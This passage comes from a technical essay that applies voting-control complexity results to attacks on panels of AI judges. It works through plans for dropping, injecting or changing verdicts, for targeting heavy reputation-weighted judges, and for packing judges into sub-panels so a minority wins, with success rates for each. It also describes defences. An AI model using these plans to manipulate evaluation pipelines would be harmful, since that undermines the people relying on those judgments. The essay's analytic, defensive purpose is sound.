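- one sequence of future ballots with which the chair fails by never deleting anyone
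- for each voter in the sequence, a proof that the chair also fails by making the first deletion there

After the first deletion, the chair has k − 1 deletions left. By assumption, a short proof of failure exists for each position that the first deletion could lead to. There is only one such position per voter, so all the proofs together are still short.

Some rules do make the constant-budget problem coNP-complete, again with only two candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues show this with a budget of zero. The formula is still in a candidate's name, but now the ballots set all the variables. The chair is certain to succeed exactly when the formula is true for every assignment, so deciding whether success is certain means solving the tautology problem.

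A chair with a budget of zero cannot delete any voters, so this hardness comes entirely from working out whether some combination of future ballots would be bad for the chair. I doubt this would discourage many attackers, because they can delete an unfavourable vote without first finding out whether success is certain.

### How much the PSPACE theorem says about real elections

The theorem shows that online control is PSPACE-complete for some voting rules. It doesn't show that anyone uses such a rule, and nobody would want to, because the winners could change if the voters in the example swapped names but kept their ballots, and renaming a candidate could change the formula. Some real procedures do depend on who casts each vote, for example when one judge has a veto, but they don't involve reading a formula out of a name.

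Hemaspaandra and colleagues call their rules "suitably constructed" and explain that they wanted to find the greatest complexity online control can have. An artificial rule is enough for that purpose. It shows that, unless P = PSPACE, no general method can quickly solve the chair's problem for every rule whose winners are easy to compute. Finding out whether a particular rule is hard requires studying that rule.

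The other limitation is that the chair wants a guaranteed result. Hemaspaandra and colleagues acknowledge that all the future voters might be hostile and that the chair cannot change any ballot. Under many natural rules, the answer will therefore often be an easy "no". Their constructed rule avoids this because no ballot is inherently bad for the chair. Ranking b first makes a variable true, which may help or hurt the chair depending on the formula and the other variables. They also point out that the problem can start late in an election, when the votes already cast may give the chair a real chance of a guarantee. They hoped that others would study less pessimistic models.

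An attacker who can't guarantee success can still have a good chance of it. Suppose that each of the nine judges accepts with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the attacker can drop two verdicts. Before the first verdict the attacker has no guarantee, since all nine judges might reject. But an attacker who drops the first two rejections gets the submission accepted whenever at least four judges accept, which happens about 75% of the time. Without an attack, the submission is accepted 50% of the time. A 75% chance might be enough for an attacker who can try again with another submission.

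### Natural voting rules

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe asked in the 2012 conference version of *Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* whether online control is PSPACE-complete for any "highly natural, existing systems". The question was still open in their 2016 revision. The only natural rule they had studied was plurality, for which online control by adding or deleting voters is in P.

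The main later result is in Neveling's 2021 thesis, *A Computational Complexity Study of Various Types of Electoral Control*, which includes joint work with Rothe. Neveling proved that online control by adding voters and by deleting voters are both coNP-hard under Borda, whether the control is constructive or destructive. The proof uses a budget of zero, as does the proof for the constructed rule for constant budgets.

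A small election shows where the difficulty comes from. Four people have voted on candidates p, x, y and z, two more are still to vote, and the chair wants to stop p from winning. The table shows the Borda points from each ballot.

| | p | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: x, y, z, p | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 2: y, z, x, p | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3: z, x, y, p | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 4: p, x, y, z | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
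| **Score so far** | **3** | **8** | **7** | **6** |
| Voter 5: p, z, x, y | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Voter 6: p, y, z, x | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Final score** | **9** | **9** | **9** | **9** |

After four votes p is far behind, but the last two voters can still make p one of the winners by producing a four-way tie, so the chair has no guarantee. If both rank p first, p ends with nine points. For p to be among the winners, x can then gain at most one point, y at most two and z at most three. The two ballots give x, y and z exactly six points between them, so each must gain exactly its maximum. If both voted p, z, y, x, for example, z would finish with ten points and win alone.

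With many candidates, it is hard to work out whether the points can be made to fit. Davies and colleagues and Betzler and colleagues had already proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether two voters acting together can make a given candidate win a Borda election. Neveling treated those two voters as the future voters in an online election. A chair who wants to stop the candidate can guarantee it exactly when the two voters cannot make the candidate win, so the chair's problem is coNP-hard.

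Together with the theorem about constant budgets, this makes the problem coNP-complete for Borda whenever the budget is constant. If the budget can grow, we know only that the problem for Borda is coNP-hard and in PSPACE. None of these later results shows PSPACE-completeness for a natural rule.

The Borda result is more relevant to real elections than the constructed rule, but it depends on having many candidates. Two voters can cast only 14,400 combinations of ballots when there are five candidates, and a computer can check them all, but there are about 6 × 10³⁶ combinations with 20 candidates. A panel that ranks 20 answers by Borda score could therefore produce hard instances, though the proof concerns only whether the chair can be certain of the result.

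Results on bribery give some further evidence that natural rules are easier than the worst case. *The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2021) shows that online bribery can also be PSPACE-complete. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, however, it is not PSPACE-complete for any of the natural rules they studied.

### When candidates arrive one at a time

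Online candidate control is a separate problem with a similar name, in which all the voters are present from the start and the candidates arrive one by one. Each voter inserts the new candidate into their ranking, and the chair must immediately decide whether to keep the candidate.

*The Complexity of Controlling Candidate-Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) gives the example of a university department that is hiring. After each applicant's visit, the professors update their rankings and the head of the department phones the applicant. A dishonest head could scare some applicants away by telling them their office would be a shared closet in the basement, but the professors would notice if this happened too often.

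This problem can also be PSPACE-complete under a constructed rule, even with a single voter. But for natural rules, the results differ from those for voters. The table below covers constructive control by adding or deleting.

| Rule | Voters, all votes known | Voters, online | Candidates, all votes known | Candidates, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | In P | In P | NP-complete | In P |
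| Borda | NP-complete | coNP-hard | NP-complete | In P |

The Borda results for online candidate control first appeared in *Solving Seven Open Problems of Offline and Online Control in Borda Elections* (Neveling and Rothe, 2017).

The problem of controlling candidates becomes easier when the chair knows less, because the chair is asking for a guarantee. In the worst case, every voter will rank a new candidate first, so a single future candidate whom the chair dislikes and cannot exclude rules out a guarantee. The online chair therefore often only needs to count, whereas a chair who knows all the rankings has to search for a combination of candidates that works.

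Even a candidate the chair likes can hurt the chair by splitting the vote. Suppose a liked candidate leads a disliked one 5–4 under plurality, and another liked candidate then arrives and takes two of the leader's votes. The disliked candidate now wins with four votes against three and two. The algorithm for plurality therefore checks whether future candidates could split the vote enough to make a disliked candidate win.

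Candidate control could matter for a panel of AI judges that ranks a growing list of submissions. The panel of nine can only accept or reject, so the attacker can control only the voters and doesn't face the problem of fitting Borda points together.

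## Why majority and plurality panels are easy to attack

When each judge names a single verdict and the most common verdict wins, an attacker can tell by counting whether an attack is certain to work. The plurality algorithm of Hemaspaandra and colleagues only counts, and when the choice is between accept and reject, it only needs to check one inequality.

### Dropping verdicts

The attacker on the panel of nine wants acceptance, and a tie is a rejection. Say the pipeline has counted a accepts and b rejects, r judges have yet to vote, and the attacker can still drop k verdicts. Acceptance is certain exactly when

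a > b + max(0, r − k).

In the worst case for the attacker, all r judges reject. The attacker can drop at most k of those verdicts, so at least max(0, r − k) are counted. If the inequality fails, the attacker loses in this case whatever they do. If it holds, the attacker can win by dropping the next k rejections as they come, because at most max(0, r − k) other rejections can be counted and any accepts only help.

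Here is a panel that stands at 4–1 with four judges to come:

| Verdicts the attacker can still drop | Worst final count | Is acceptance certain? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4–5 | No |
| 1 | 4–4 | No, because a tie is a rejection |
| 2 | 4–3 | Yes |

An attacker who wants the submission rejected drops accepts instead, and has an advantage because a tie means rejection. Rejection is certain when b ≥ a + max(0, r − k). For example, at 4–4, with one judge to come and one verdict left to drop, this attacker can guarantee rejection, but an attacker who wants acceptance can't guarantee it.

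Both inequalities are special cases of the plurality algorithm. In the formal model, a constructive chair needs only a shared win, which gives the inequality with ≥. A destructive chair must prevent the disliked option from even sharing the win, which gives the one with >. Our attacker's problem is therefore exactly destructive control against "reject", even though the attacker wants something accepted.

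With more than two options, the chair sorts them into acceptable and disliked ones. Let a be the current highest count of any acceptable option, and L the current highest count of any disliked one. Future votes do the most damage if they all go to the leading disliked option, so the chair compares a with L + max(0, r − k). The chair keeps every vote for an acceptable option, and deletes a vote for a disliked option only if that option leads the disliked ones or is tied for the lead. Counting such a vote raises L by one. Deleting it leaves one fewer deletion for later, which raises max(0, r − k) by at most one, so deleting is never worse. A vote for a disliked option that is behind leaves L unchanged, so it is better to save the deletion.

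### Adding verdicts

When adding voters, the attacker decides only about outside judges, who correspond to unregistered voters. If r is now the number of registered judges still to come, acceptance is certain exactly when

a > b + r.

The number of additions the attacker has left doesn't affect whether acceptance is already certain, because the attacker can't alter a ballot and, in the worst case, every outside judge who arrives later will want to reject. Additions help only once a favourable judge has arrived. At 3–1 with two registered judges to come, acceptance isn't certain, because the count could end at 3–3. If an outside judge now votes to accept and the attacker can add that verdict, the count becomes 4–1. The worst final result is then 4–3, so acceptance is certain.

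Adding looks much weaker than deleting here only because of what the model assumes about the outside judges. If the attacker knows that m of those still to come will vote to accept, for instance because the attacker runs them, the condition becomes a + min(k, m) > b + r. Each addition then helps the attacker as much as a deletion.

When several options are acceptable, the plurality algorithm adds anyone who votes for one of them until the budget runs out. Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out that this can waste an addition on an option that ends up with few votes. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because in the worst case no further supporters arrive.

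### How much an attacker loses by not seeing the future

Most attackers will never reach a point where success is certain. On the panel of nine with two deletions, the earliest that point can come is after four straight accepts. But an attacker who only wants a good chance of success can follow the same plan from the start and delete the first k rejections.

With two options, deleting the first k rejections works as well as any plan, even one made after seeing all nine verdicts. Suppose the judges cast A accepts and R rejects in total. An attacker who sees every verdict in advance can still delete at most k rejections, and it doesn't matter which, because they all count the same. Either way, the panel ends with A accepts and max(0, R − k) rejects. The uncertainty that makes online control so hard under the artificial two-candidate rule therefore doesn't weaken this attack.

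If each judge accepts with probability 0.4, independently of the others, the submission has about a 27% chance of getting the five accepts it needs without an attack. With two deletions, it needs only four accepts, which raises the chance to about 52%. These figures depend on the judges being independent, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

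The next table extends the calculation to other budgets. Injected evaluators always vote to accept, and an attacker who can change verdicts turns rejects into accepts.

| Budget | Accepts needed if the attacker drops or injects | Chance | Accepts needed if the attacker changes verdicts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 27% | 5 | 27% |
| 1 | 5 | 27% | 4 | 52% |
| 2 | 4 | 52% | 3 | 77% |
| 3 | 4 | 52% | 2 | 93% |
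| 4 | 3 | 77% | 1 | 99% |

With nine judges and ties counted as rejections, deleting one verdict doesn't help the attacker, because it turns the closest possible defeat, 4–5, into a 4–4 tie. With ten judges, one deletion could turn a 5–5 tie into a 5–4 win. An operator can therefore get modest protection just by keeping the number of judges odd and breaking ties toward rejection, which forces the attacker to interfere at least twice.

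### What one vote does to the margin

The columns differ because the actions don't all move the margin equally, where the margin is the leader's votes minus those of its closest rival. With two options, adding or dropping a vote moves the margin by one, while changing a vote moves it by two because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. To reverse a 3–6 defeat, an attacker has to drop four rejections (3–2) or inject four accepts (7–6), but needs to change only two verdicts (5–4).

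The same arithmetic appears in research on protecting classifiers against corrupted training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes an older defence that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. One corrupted label can affect only one classifier, and at worst it changes that classifier's vote. The prediction is therefore safe if the number of corrupted labels is at most half the vote gap between the top two classes, with a small adjustment for ties. If 60 classifiers vote for one class and 41 for another, nine corrupted labels cannot change the result, because the vote would still be 51–50. An attacker who could only make classifiers drop out would need to remove at least 19.

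Mohgaonkar and colleagues then show that this guarantee is often too conservative, because many classifiers can withstand several corrupted labels before their vote changes. Likewise, an AI panel's margin gives the number of verdicts an attacker must change, but it doesn't measure how much work each change takes.

With three or more options, adding votes is no longer equivalent to dropping them. Suppose two of nine judges choose accept, four choose revise and three choose reject. The attacker wants accept to get more votes than either of the others.

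| Action | Votes needed | Final count (accept–revise–reject) |
|---|---|---|
| Inject accepts | 3 | 5–4–3 |
| Drop verdicts | 5 | 2–1–1 |
| Change verdicts to accept | 2 | 4–2–3 |

Injecting an accept verdict improves accept's margin over both rival verdicts by one vote, while dropping a rival verdict improves it over only that rival. If injecting one evaluator is as easy as suppressing one, an attacker who can do either should therefore prefer injecting on a panel with many possible verdicts.

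### Dropping a verdict for the wrong rival

With a third verdict, the attacker also needs to know how later judges will vote, which is unnecessary with only two. Suppose a panel has nine judges, a submission passes only if accept gets more votes than revise and more than reject, and an attacker who wants it to pass can delete one vote. The first judge votes "revise", and the attacker deletes that vote. Four of the remaining judges then vote to accept and four to reject, so the submission fails on a tie, but it would have passed if the attacker had saved the deletion for a reject vote.

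| What the attacker drops | Accept | Revise | Reject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first verdict, "revise" | 4 | 0 | 4 | Tie, so not accepted |
| Any one "reject" | 4 | 1 | 3 | Accepted |

The attacker used the deletion on a vote for an option that no other judge chose. An attacker who had seen all nine verdicts would have saved the deletion for a vote for the other rival.

The same mistake can lose an attack that was certain to succeed. Suppose the count is four accepts, two revises and no rejects, the current judge says "reject", and two judges are still to come. If the attacker drops this verdict, the last two judges can both say "revise" and force a 4–4 tie. If the attacker lets it through, the count is 4–2–1 and acceptance is certain, because the attacker can still drop one of the last two verdicts and neither rival can get more than three votes. To avoid this mistake, the plurality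 algorithm deletes votes only for the leading rival.

Always waiting can also fail. At 3–3–1, the eighth judge says "revise". If the attacker waits and the ninth judge accepts, accept and revise tie at four each, and the attacker can no longer drop a "revise" verdict. Dropping the eighth verdict would have left accept ahead, 4–3–1.

These errors make an attack on a three-way panel less efficient, but they don't make it hard to plan. The attacker's best decision depends on the three vote counts, the number of judges left, and the number of deletions left, and a short program can compute it for every combination.

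### Judges with different weights

Some systems give more weight to agents with a good record. *MiniRep* (2026) does this for debates in which several language models discuss a question before a program combines their answers. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes reputation-weighted votes for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Unequal votes might seem to restore some of the computational difficulty, because the attacker now has to choose which judges to suppress.

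For accept or reject, the choice is simple. Let a and b be the total weights of the accepts and rejects counted so far, W the total weight of the judges still to come, and H the combined weight of the k heaviest of them. Acceptance is certain exactly when

a > b + W − H.

If all remaining judges reject, the attacker's best option is to drop the k heaviest verdicts, which leaves a weight of W − H. To guarantee success in every other case, the attacker can reserve the deletions for those k judges and drop each one's verdict if it is a rejection. This requires only a sorted list of weights.

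The attacker can no longer just drop the first k rejections. Suppose accept leads by 4 to 1 in weight, judges of weight 1, 1 and 3 are still to vote in that order, and the attacker has one deletion. The attacker can guarantee success, because even if all three reject, dropping the heaviest verdict leaves reject with only 1 + 5 − 3 = 3. But if the first of these judges rejects and the attacker drops that verdict, the other two can add 4 to the reject side, and reject wins 5–4. The attacker should let the first verdict stand and wait for the judge of weight 3. In general, the attacker should drop a rejection if it weighs at least as much as the k-th heaviest judge still to come, or if fewer than k judges remain.

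This assumes that the attacker knows the weights and that they stay fixed during the vote. *MiniRep* also rates agents on how they behave in the current task, so an attacker there would have to work with upper and lower limits on each weight. But weighting gives the attacker better targets, because dropping a rejection of weight 5 moves the margin by five, for what may be the same effort as dropping one of weight 1. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that its reputation system works only if honest agents hold a majority of the weight, and that a majority of the agents is not enough.

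When the chair knows all the votes in advance, weighted plurality is easy to attack too. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra proved this for any fixed number of candidates in *Weighted Electoral Control* (2013), and proved the same for rules under which each voter approves a fixed number of candidates. The chair only needs to add or delete the heaviest voters among those who cast the same ballot, so the problem reduces to deciding how many to take from each group. As in the formula above, the budget in their model limits the number of voters added or deleted, not their weight.

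Weights do restore hardness for some other rules. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that adding and deleting weighted voters is NP-complete under Borda with as few as three candidates. In their example, one registered voter of weight 1 ranks the candidates b, p, a. The chair wants p to win and can add two voters who rank them a, p, b, one of weight 1 and the other of weight 2.

| Voter added | p | a | b | Does p win? |
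|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Weight 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes, in a tie |
| Weight 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | No |

The heavier voter does more to bring p level with b, but it pushes a too far ahead. With many voters to choose from, the chair may have to find some whose weights add up to exactly the right total. This is Partition, the classic NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

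Ties can cause the same difficulty with only two options. *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections* (2013) concerns voters who coordinate their own ballots in a weighted plurality election. Deciding whether they can succeed is in P if a shared win counts as a success, but coNP-hard if there has to be a single winner. In the proof, the manipulators don't care which candidate wins as long as there is no tie. The equivalent on an AI panel would be an attacker who accepts either verdict but wants to avoid a tie, perhaps because tied submissions go to a human reviewer. Judges of weight 5, 4, 3 and 2 can tie, since 5 + 2 = 4 + 3, but judges of weight 5, 5, 3 and 1 can't, although their total is also 14. With hundreds of judges and very large weights, it may be infeasible to determine whether a tie is possible.

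That is a strange goal. An attacker who only wants acceptance doesn't have this problem, because a tie is no worse for them than a clear rejection. Even for an attacker who wants to avoid ties, Partition is hard only when the numbers are enormous. If every reputation score is a whole number from 1 to 100, then 200 judges have a total weight of at most 20,000, and a program can list every possible sum. I don't think reputation weights give a panel of ordinary size any computational protection.

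### Any rule that only counts ballots

So far, the easy cases have each had their own shortcut. A more general argument shows that online control by adding or deleting voters is in P under every voting rule that meets these conditions:

- The rule is anonymous, meaning that the result depends only on how many ballots of each kind there are.
- The number of options is fixed, so it does not grow with the number of voters.
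- A program can find the winners in polynomial time.

Majority and plurality panels are easy to attack because many different voting histories leave the attacker in the same position. Suppose that seven of nine judges have voted, the attacker has deleted one verdict out of a budget of two, and the count is 4–2. Many histories lead to this point, but under an anonymous rule, neither the order of the votes nor the identities of the judges who accepted can affect the result. The attacker needs to know only how many judges have voted and how many verdicts of each kind have been counted. The number of deletions used is the number of judges who have voted minus the total number of verdicts counted.

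The program therefore makes a table with one entry for each possible position and fills it in from the end:

1. When everyone has voted, an entry is "certain" if the rule gives the chair the desired result with those counts.
2. For an earlier position, the program considers every ballot the next voter could cast. The chair can count the ballot, or delete it if the budget allows, and each choice leads to an entry that the program has already filled in.
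3. The position is "certain" if, for every possible ballot, at least one of those choices leads to a "certain" entry.

In the example, the count is 4–2 and two judges have yet to vote. If the next judge accepts, the count is 5–2. If the next judge rejects and the attacker doesn't delete that verdict, the count is 4–3 and the attacker can still delete the last one. Both positions are certain, so 4–2 is certain too. At 3–3, a rejection leaves the attacker with either a 3–4 count and one deletion or a 3–3 count and none. The attacker loses from either position if the last judge also rejects, so 3–3 isn't certain.

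The chair already knows the current voter's ballot and decides about that voter by looking up the two entries that the available choices lead to. Adding voters works the same way. The chair may leave out only unregistered voters, and knows from the voting order whether the next voter is registered.

Each table entry records a position in the sequence and a count for each of the B kinds of ballot. Each of these B + 1 numbers is at most n, the number of voters, so the table has at most (n + 1)^(B + 1) entries. If ballots are rankings of m options, B is at most m!, which is constant when m is fixed. The table's size is therefore polynomial in n, and the program does only a small amount of work on each entry.

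| Panel | Branches without merging | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges, accept or reject | 262,144 | 220 |
| 100 judges, accept or reject | About 10⁶⁰ | 176,851 |
| 100 judges, three verdicts | About 10⁷⁷ | About 4.6 million |

The program can also use the same table to find the best chance of success if the judges vote independently with known probabilities. It stores a probability in each entry, computed by taking the better of the chair's choices for each possible ballot and then averaging over the ballots. This determines whether an attacker who would settle for a 90% chance can get one, and it shows when to save a deletion on a panel with three verdicts.

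Other researchers have used this kind of merging for different problems. In *Stackelberg Voting Games*, Xia and Conitzer (2010) studied strategic voters who vote in turn, each knowing the later voters' preferences. They predicted the result with a similar table, which is efficient for any anonymous rule when the number of options is constant. In *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (2010), a strategic voter's best move also depends on how many votes each candidate has so far, not on who cast them. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (2010) shows that when the chair knows all the ballots and the number of candidates is fixed, voter control is easy under scoring rules such as Borda, because the number of possible rankings is limited. *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* (2016) shows that control remains easy even when the input lists only how many voters cast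 each ballot, which can make the input very short.

The argument explains why the two-candidate PSPACE result needed a rule that depends on the voters' names. Writing a formula into a candidate's name would not have been enough, because under an anonymous rule the chair could evaluate the formula once for each possible final count and fill in the rest of the table from there. Unless P = PSPACE, no anonymous rule with a fixed number of options and easily computed winners can make online control by adding or deleting voters PSPACE-complete.

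A polynomial bound can still be impractical here, because its exponent grows with the number of possible ballots. If 100 judges rank three options, there are six possible ballots and the table has about 26 billion entries. With four options, there are 24 possible ballots and about 10²⁶ entries, which is far too many. Specific voting rules often allow a smaller table. Under Borda, for example, the chair can store the options' scores instead of the ballots, which reduces the four-option table to fewer than 15 billion entries. The argument no longer applies when the number of options can grow without limit, so it is consistent with the hardness of Borda elections with many candidates.

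A rule can be anonymous without treating the verdicts alike. *SkillSieve* (2026) uses three language models to check add-ons for AI agents. If they disagree, they read each other's evidence and vote again. If the second vote is two for "safe" and one for "malicious", the system still treats the add-on as malicious and sends it to a human. An attack is harder to carry out under this rule because the attacker needs all three verdicts to be "safe". But planning the attack takes no more computation, since the result depends only on the number of votes for each verdict.

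Real panels can also break anonymity and still be easy to attack. If one judge has a veto, one extra column in the table records whether that judge has used it. If the panel has three security specialists and six general reviewers, the program counts the two groups separately. The table becomes unmanageable only when the rule treats many judges differently from one another, and most panels have no reason to do that.

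## Assigning voters to groups as they arrive

In control by partition, the chair splits the voters into two groups, and everyone then votes in a final between the groups' winners. In the online version, the chair assigns each voter to a group on arrival, before seeing the later ballots.

The difficulty of the chair's problem can depend on what happens when a group's vote is tied. Under the "ties promote" rule, all the tied winners advance, and under "ties eliminate", none of them do. In *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections*, Maushagen and Rothe give an example where eliminating ties makes the problem very easy. Under the veto rule, each voter names one candidate to vote against, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose there are at least three candidates and the chair wants w to win. The chair puts everyone who vetoes w in one group, where at least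 two other candidates have no vetoes and tie, so nobody advances. In the other group nobody vetoes w, so w wins alone if every rival has at least one veto. If some rival has none, no partition works. The chair can follow this plan online, because it depends only on the current ballot. Maushagen and Rothe later proved in *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups* that when ties promote, the same problem is NP-complete even with all the votes known.

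For plurality, too, partition with all the votes known is in P if ties eliminate and NP-complete if ties promote. Eliminating ties leaves at most two finalists, so a program can try every possible pair. If ties promote, the final can have many candidates who split the vote in complicated ways. Hemaspaandra and colleagues assume in all their online results that ties promote.

### Online partition under constructed rules

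Online partition can be PSPACE-complete with only two candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues again used a voting rule that evaluates a logical formula. One candidate's name is the formula, and the other candidate is called RoundOne. The rule evaluates the formula only in the group containing a voter called Marker. Each variable the chair controls has a "yes" voter and a "no" voter, and the chair sets the variable by sending one of them to Marker's group. The chair must send exactly one. The ballots of other voters in that group set the remaining variables. If the formula is true, its candidate advances alone and wins the final. Otherwise, RoundOne advances.

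With one candidate, online partition is no harder than NP if the winners are easy to compute. All ballots are identical, so future voters reveal nothing new and the chair only has to find a partition that works. For some constructed rules, this search is NP-complete. It is easy if the chair wants the candidate to win and has not placed anyone yet. The candidate must win a final in which everyone votes, and if it can, it also wins a first round with everyone in the same group, so the chair only has to check that one election.

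### What later voters can force under plurality

Online deletion and addition are easy under plurality, but partition is harder because future voters can influence who reaches the final. Lower preferences also matter, because a voter whose first choice is eliminated votes in the final for the finalist they rank highest.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that online partition under plurality is coNP-hard, using an NP-complete problem called Hitting Set. Given a list of sets and a number k, the problem is to decide whether one can choose at most k elements so that every set contains at least one of them. For the sets {x,y} and {y,z}, one element is enough because y is in both, but {x,y} and {z} require two.

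For these small puzzles with k = 1, the proof produces an election with 30 candidates: c, whom the chair wants to win, a rival w, the elements x, y and z, and 25 minor candidates. The chair has already placed 170 voters, with the same 85 ballots in each group. These are the first-round votes in each group:

| Candidate | Votes in each group |
|---|---|
| c | 8 |
| w | 8 |
| x, y and z | 7 each |
| 24 of the minor candidates | 2 each |

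Two voters remain, and nobody knows how the last one will vote. The current voter ranks a minor candidate first and w second. This ballot cannot affect who advances, but it gives w one extra vote in the final.

Without the last voter's vote, c and w tie in both groups and both advance. The last voter can bring x, y or z into the final by ranking it first, because that candidate then has eight votes and joins the tie. The two groups have identical counts, so the chair cannot prevent this by choosing the voter's group.

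The sets affect the final through four voters per set, who rank the set's members first and c next. These voters vote for a member of their set if one is in the final, and otherwise for c. The table shows what happens when the last voter ranks y first.

| Sets in the puzzle | Votes for c | Votes for w | Votes for y | Does c win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x,y} and {y,z} | 64 | 65 | 43 | No |
| {x,y} and {z} | 68 | 65 | 39 | Yes |

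With the first puzzle, y takes votes from c in both sets, and w wins by one vote. With the second puzzle, the four voters for {z} support c. Bringing in x or z instead would also leave one set without a finalist, so c is safe whatever the last voter does.

For larger puzzles, k voters arrive after the current one, and they can bring any k elements into the final. If some choice of k elements hits every set, these future voters can defeat c. If not, the chair can guarantee that c wins by putting the current voter and all later voters in the same group. The other group then sends both c and w to the final, and the future voters can add at most k elements, which always miss some set. The chair has a guarantee exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so the problem is coNP-hard. The same election shows that destructive control is coNP-hard, with w as the candidate the chair wants to stop.

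In these elections, the chair's best plan is always the same, and the only hard part is determining whether it is certain to work. A chair willing to risk failure can skip that calculation. In other plurality elections, choosing the groups may also be hard. Hemaspaandra and colleagues conjecture that the problem isn't in coNP, and if they are right, that choice must sometimes be hard. With a fixed number of options, though, the table of ballot counts from the previous section also solves partition in polynomial time, if it records each group's counts separately.

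*More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) points out that the standard model would let a chair divide a state of 100 million people into a district of three voters and a district with everyone else. The paper studies more realistic versions for plurality with ties eliminated. The problem stays in P if the groups must be equal in size, or if there are more than two groups but their number is fixed. It becomes NP-complete if some voters have to stay together, like the residents of an apartment building.

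### Why a final protects an accept-or-reject vote

Partitioning the voters cannot change the result of a majority vote between two options if everyone votes again in the final. Suppose more than half of the nine judges want to reject a submission, and an attacker divides them into groups. At least one group must have more votes to reject than to accept, because otherwise "reject" would not have a majority overall. "Reject" therefore wins that group and reaches the final. If "accept" also reaches the final, all nine judges choose between the two, and "reject" wins by the original majority.

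The same argument works for any number of groups and with the two options exchanged. With an even number of judges, an overall tie doesn't help the attacker either, because no partition can give "accept" a majority in the final. The proof assumes that each judge gives the same verdict both times, which an AI judge might not do.

Many pipelines have no such final. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) analyses nine AI workers in three teams of three. Each team's leader reports the team's majority verdict, and a supervisor takes the majority of the three reports. If each worker is independently wrong 20% of the time, this system is wrong 3.02% of the time, compared with 1.96% for a single vote among all nine.

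The two methods disagree on 54 of the 512 possible combinations of votes. In half of these, two teams have two accepts each and the third has none. The supervisor accepts because two of the three teams do, even though five of the nine workers voted to reject. Krishnamaneni studied errors rather than attacks, but an attacker who assigns judges to teams can produce this arrangement deliberately.

### Seating four accepts

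The attacker can do this online by reserving places:

| Panel | Places for accepts | Places for rejects | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Reject |

If the attacker knows that exactly four judges will accept, this works in any order of arrival. There are four places for accepts and five for rejects, so each new judge can take a free place of the right kind. If more than four accept, the extra ones can take places reserved for rejects.

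The attacker doesn't need to know the total in advance. With three or fewer accepts, no arrangement can give two panels a majority for acceptance, so the attacker loses nothing by following the plan. If each judge independently accepts with probability 0.4, the submission passes about 52% of the time. The attacker would get the same pass rate by dropping two verdicts from a single panel of nine, but here does so without removing any. An attacker who wants a rejection can similarly get one despite five accepts, by arranging them 3–1–1.

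If the attacker can also choose the panels' sizes, two accepting judges out of nine are enough. The attacker puts each of them alone on a panel and the other seven judges on the third. An operator should therefore at least keep the panels equal in size.

Even when panels are equal, a minority can win. The attacker needs just over half the judges on just over half the panels, which is a little more than a quarter of all the judges if there are many panels. The same is true of electoral districts, and *Political districting without geography* (2021) shows that a party with 41% of the vote can win eight of ten equal districts. *Equitable voting rules* (2018) shows that an even smaller minority can win with extra tiers, where the decision of a group of panels counts as one vote in a larger panel.

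| Judges | Arrangement | Accepts needed if the attacker assigns judges | Accepts needed in a single vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 panels of 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 25 | 5 panels of 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 81 | 9 panels of 9 | 25 | 41 |
| 81 | Four tiers, in threes | 16 | 41 |

Böttcher and Kernell (2021) found in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* that, even without an attacker, two-tier voting is least accurate when the number of groups is about equal to the number of voters in each. This result assumes that voters are independent and each right more than half the time. They also found that tiers can do better than a direct vote when groups differ in how competent their members are and how often they abstain.

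Restricting which groups voters can join can make the attacker's problem harder. *Manipulating Districts to Win Elections* (Eiben, Fomin and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who chooses where to put ballot boxes, with each voter using the nearest one. This problem is NP-complete with as few as four parties. But AI judges have no locations that determine their panels, and when any judge can join any panel, the attacker only needs to keep track of the free places.

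### Assigning judges before they vote

The seating plan requires the attacker to know a judge's verdict when assigning that judge to a panel. But a pipeline usually assigns a judge before getting the verdict, so the attacker has to predict it, perhaps by running the same model beforehand.

In experiments with people whose ratings train an AI judge, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) found in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that past judgments can also be a good enough guide. The attacker chooses who rates which item, but cannot change any rating, anyone's workload or the number of ratings per item. If one rater is strict about health advice and another about politics, giving each the subject they are strict about makes both sets of ratings harsher, though both answer honestly.

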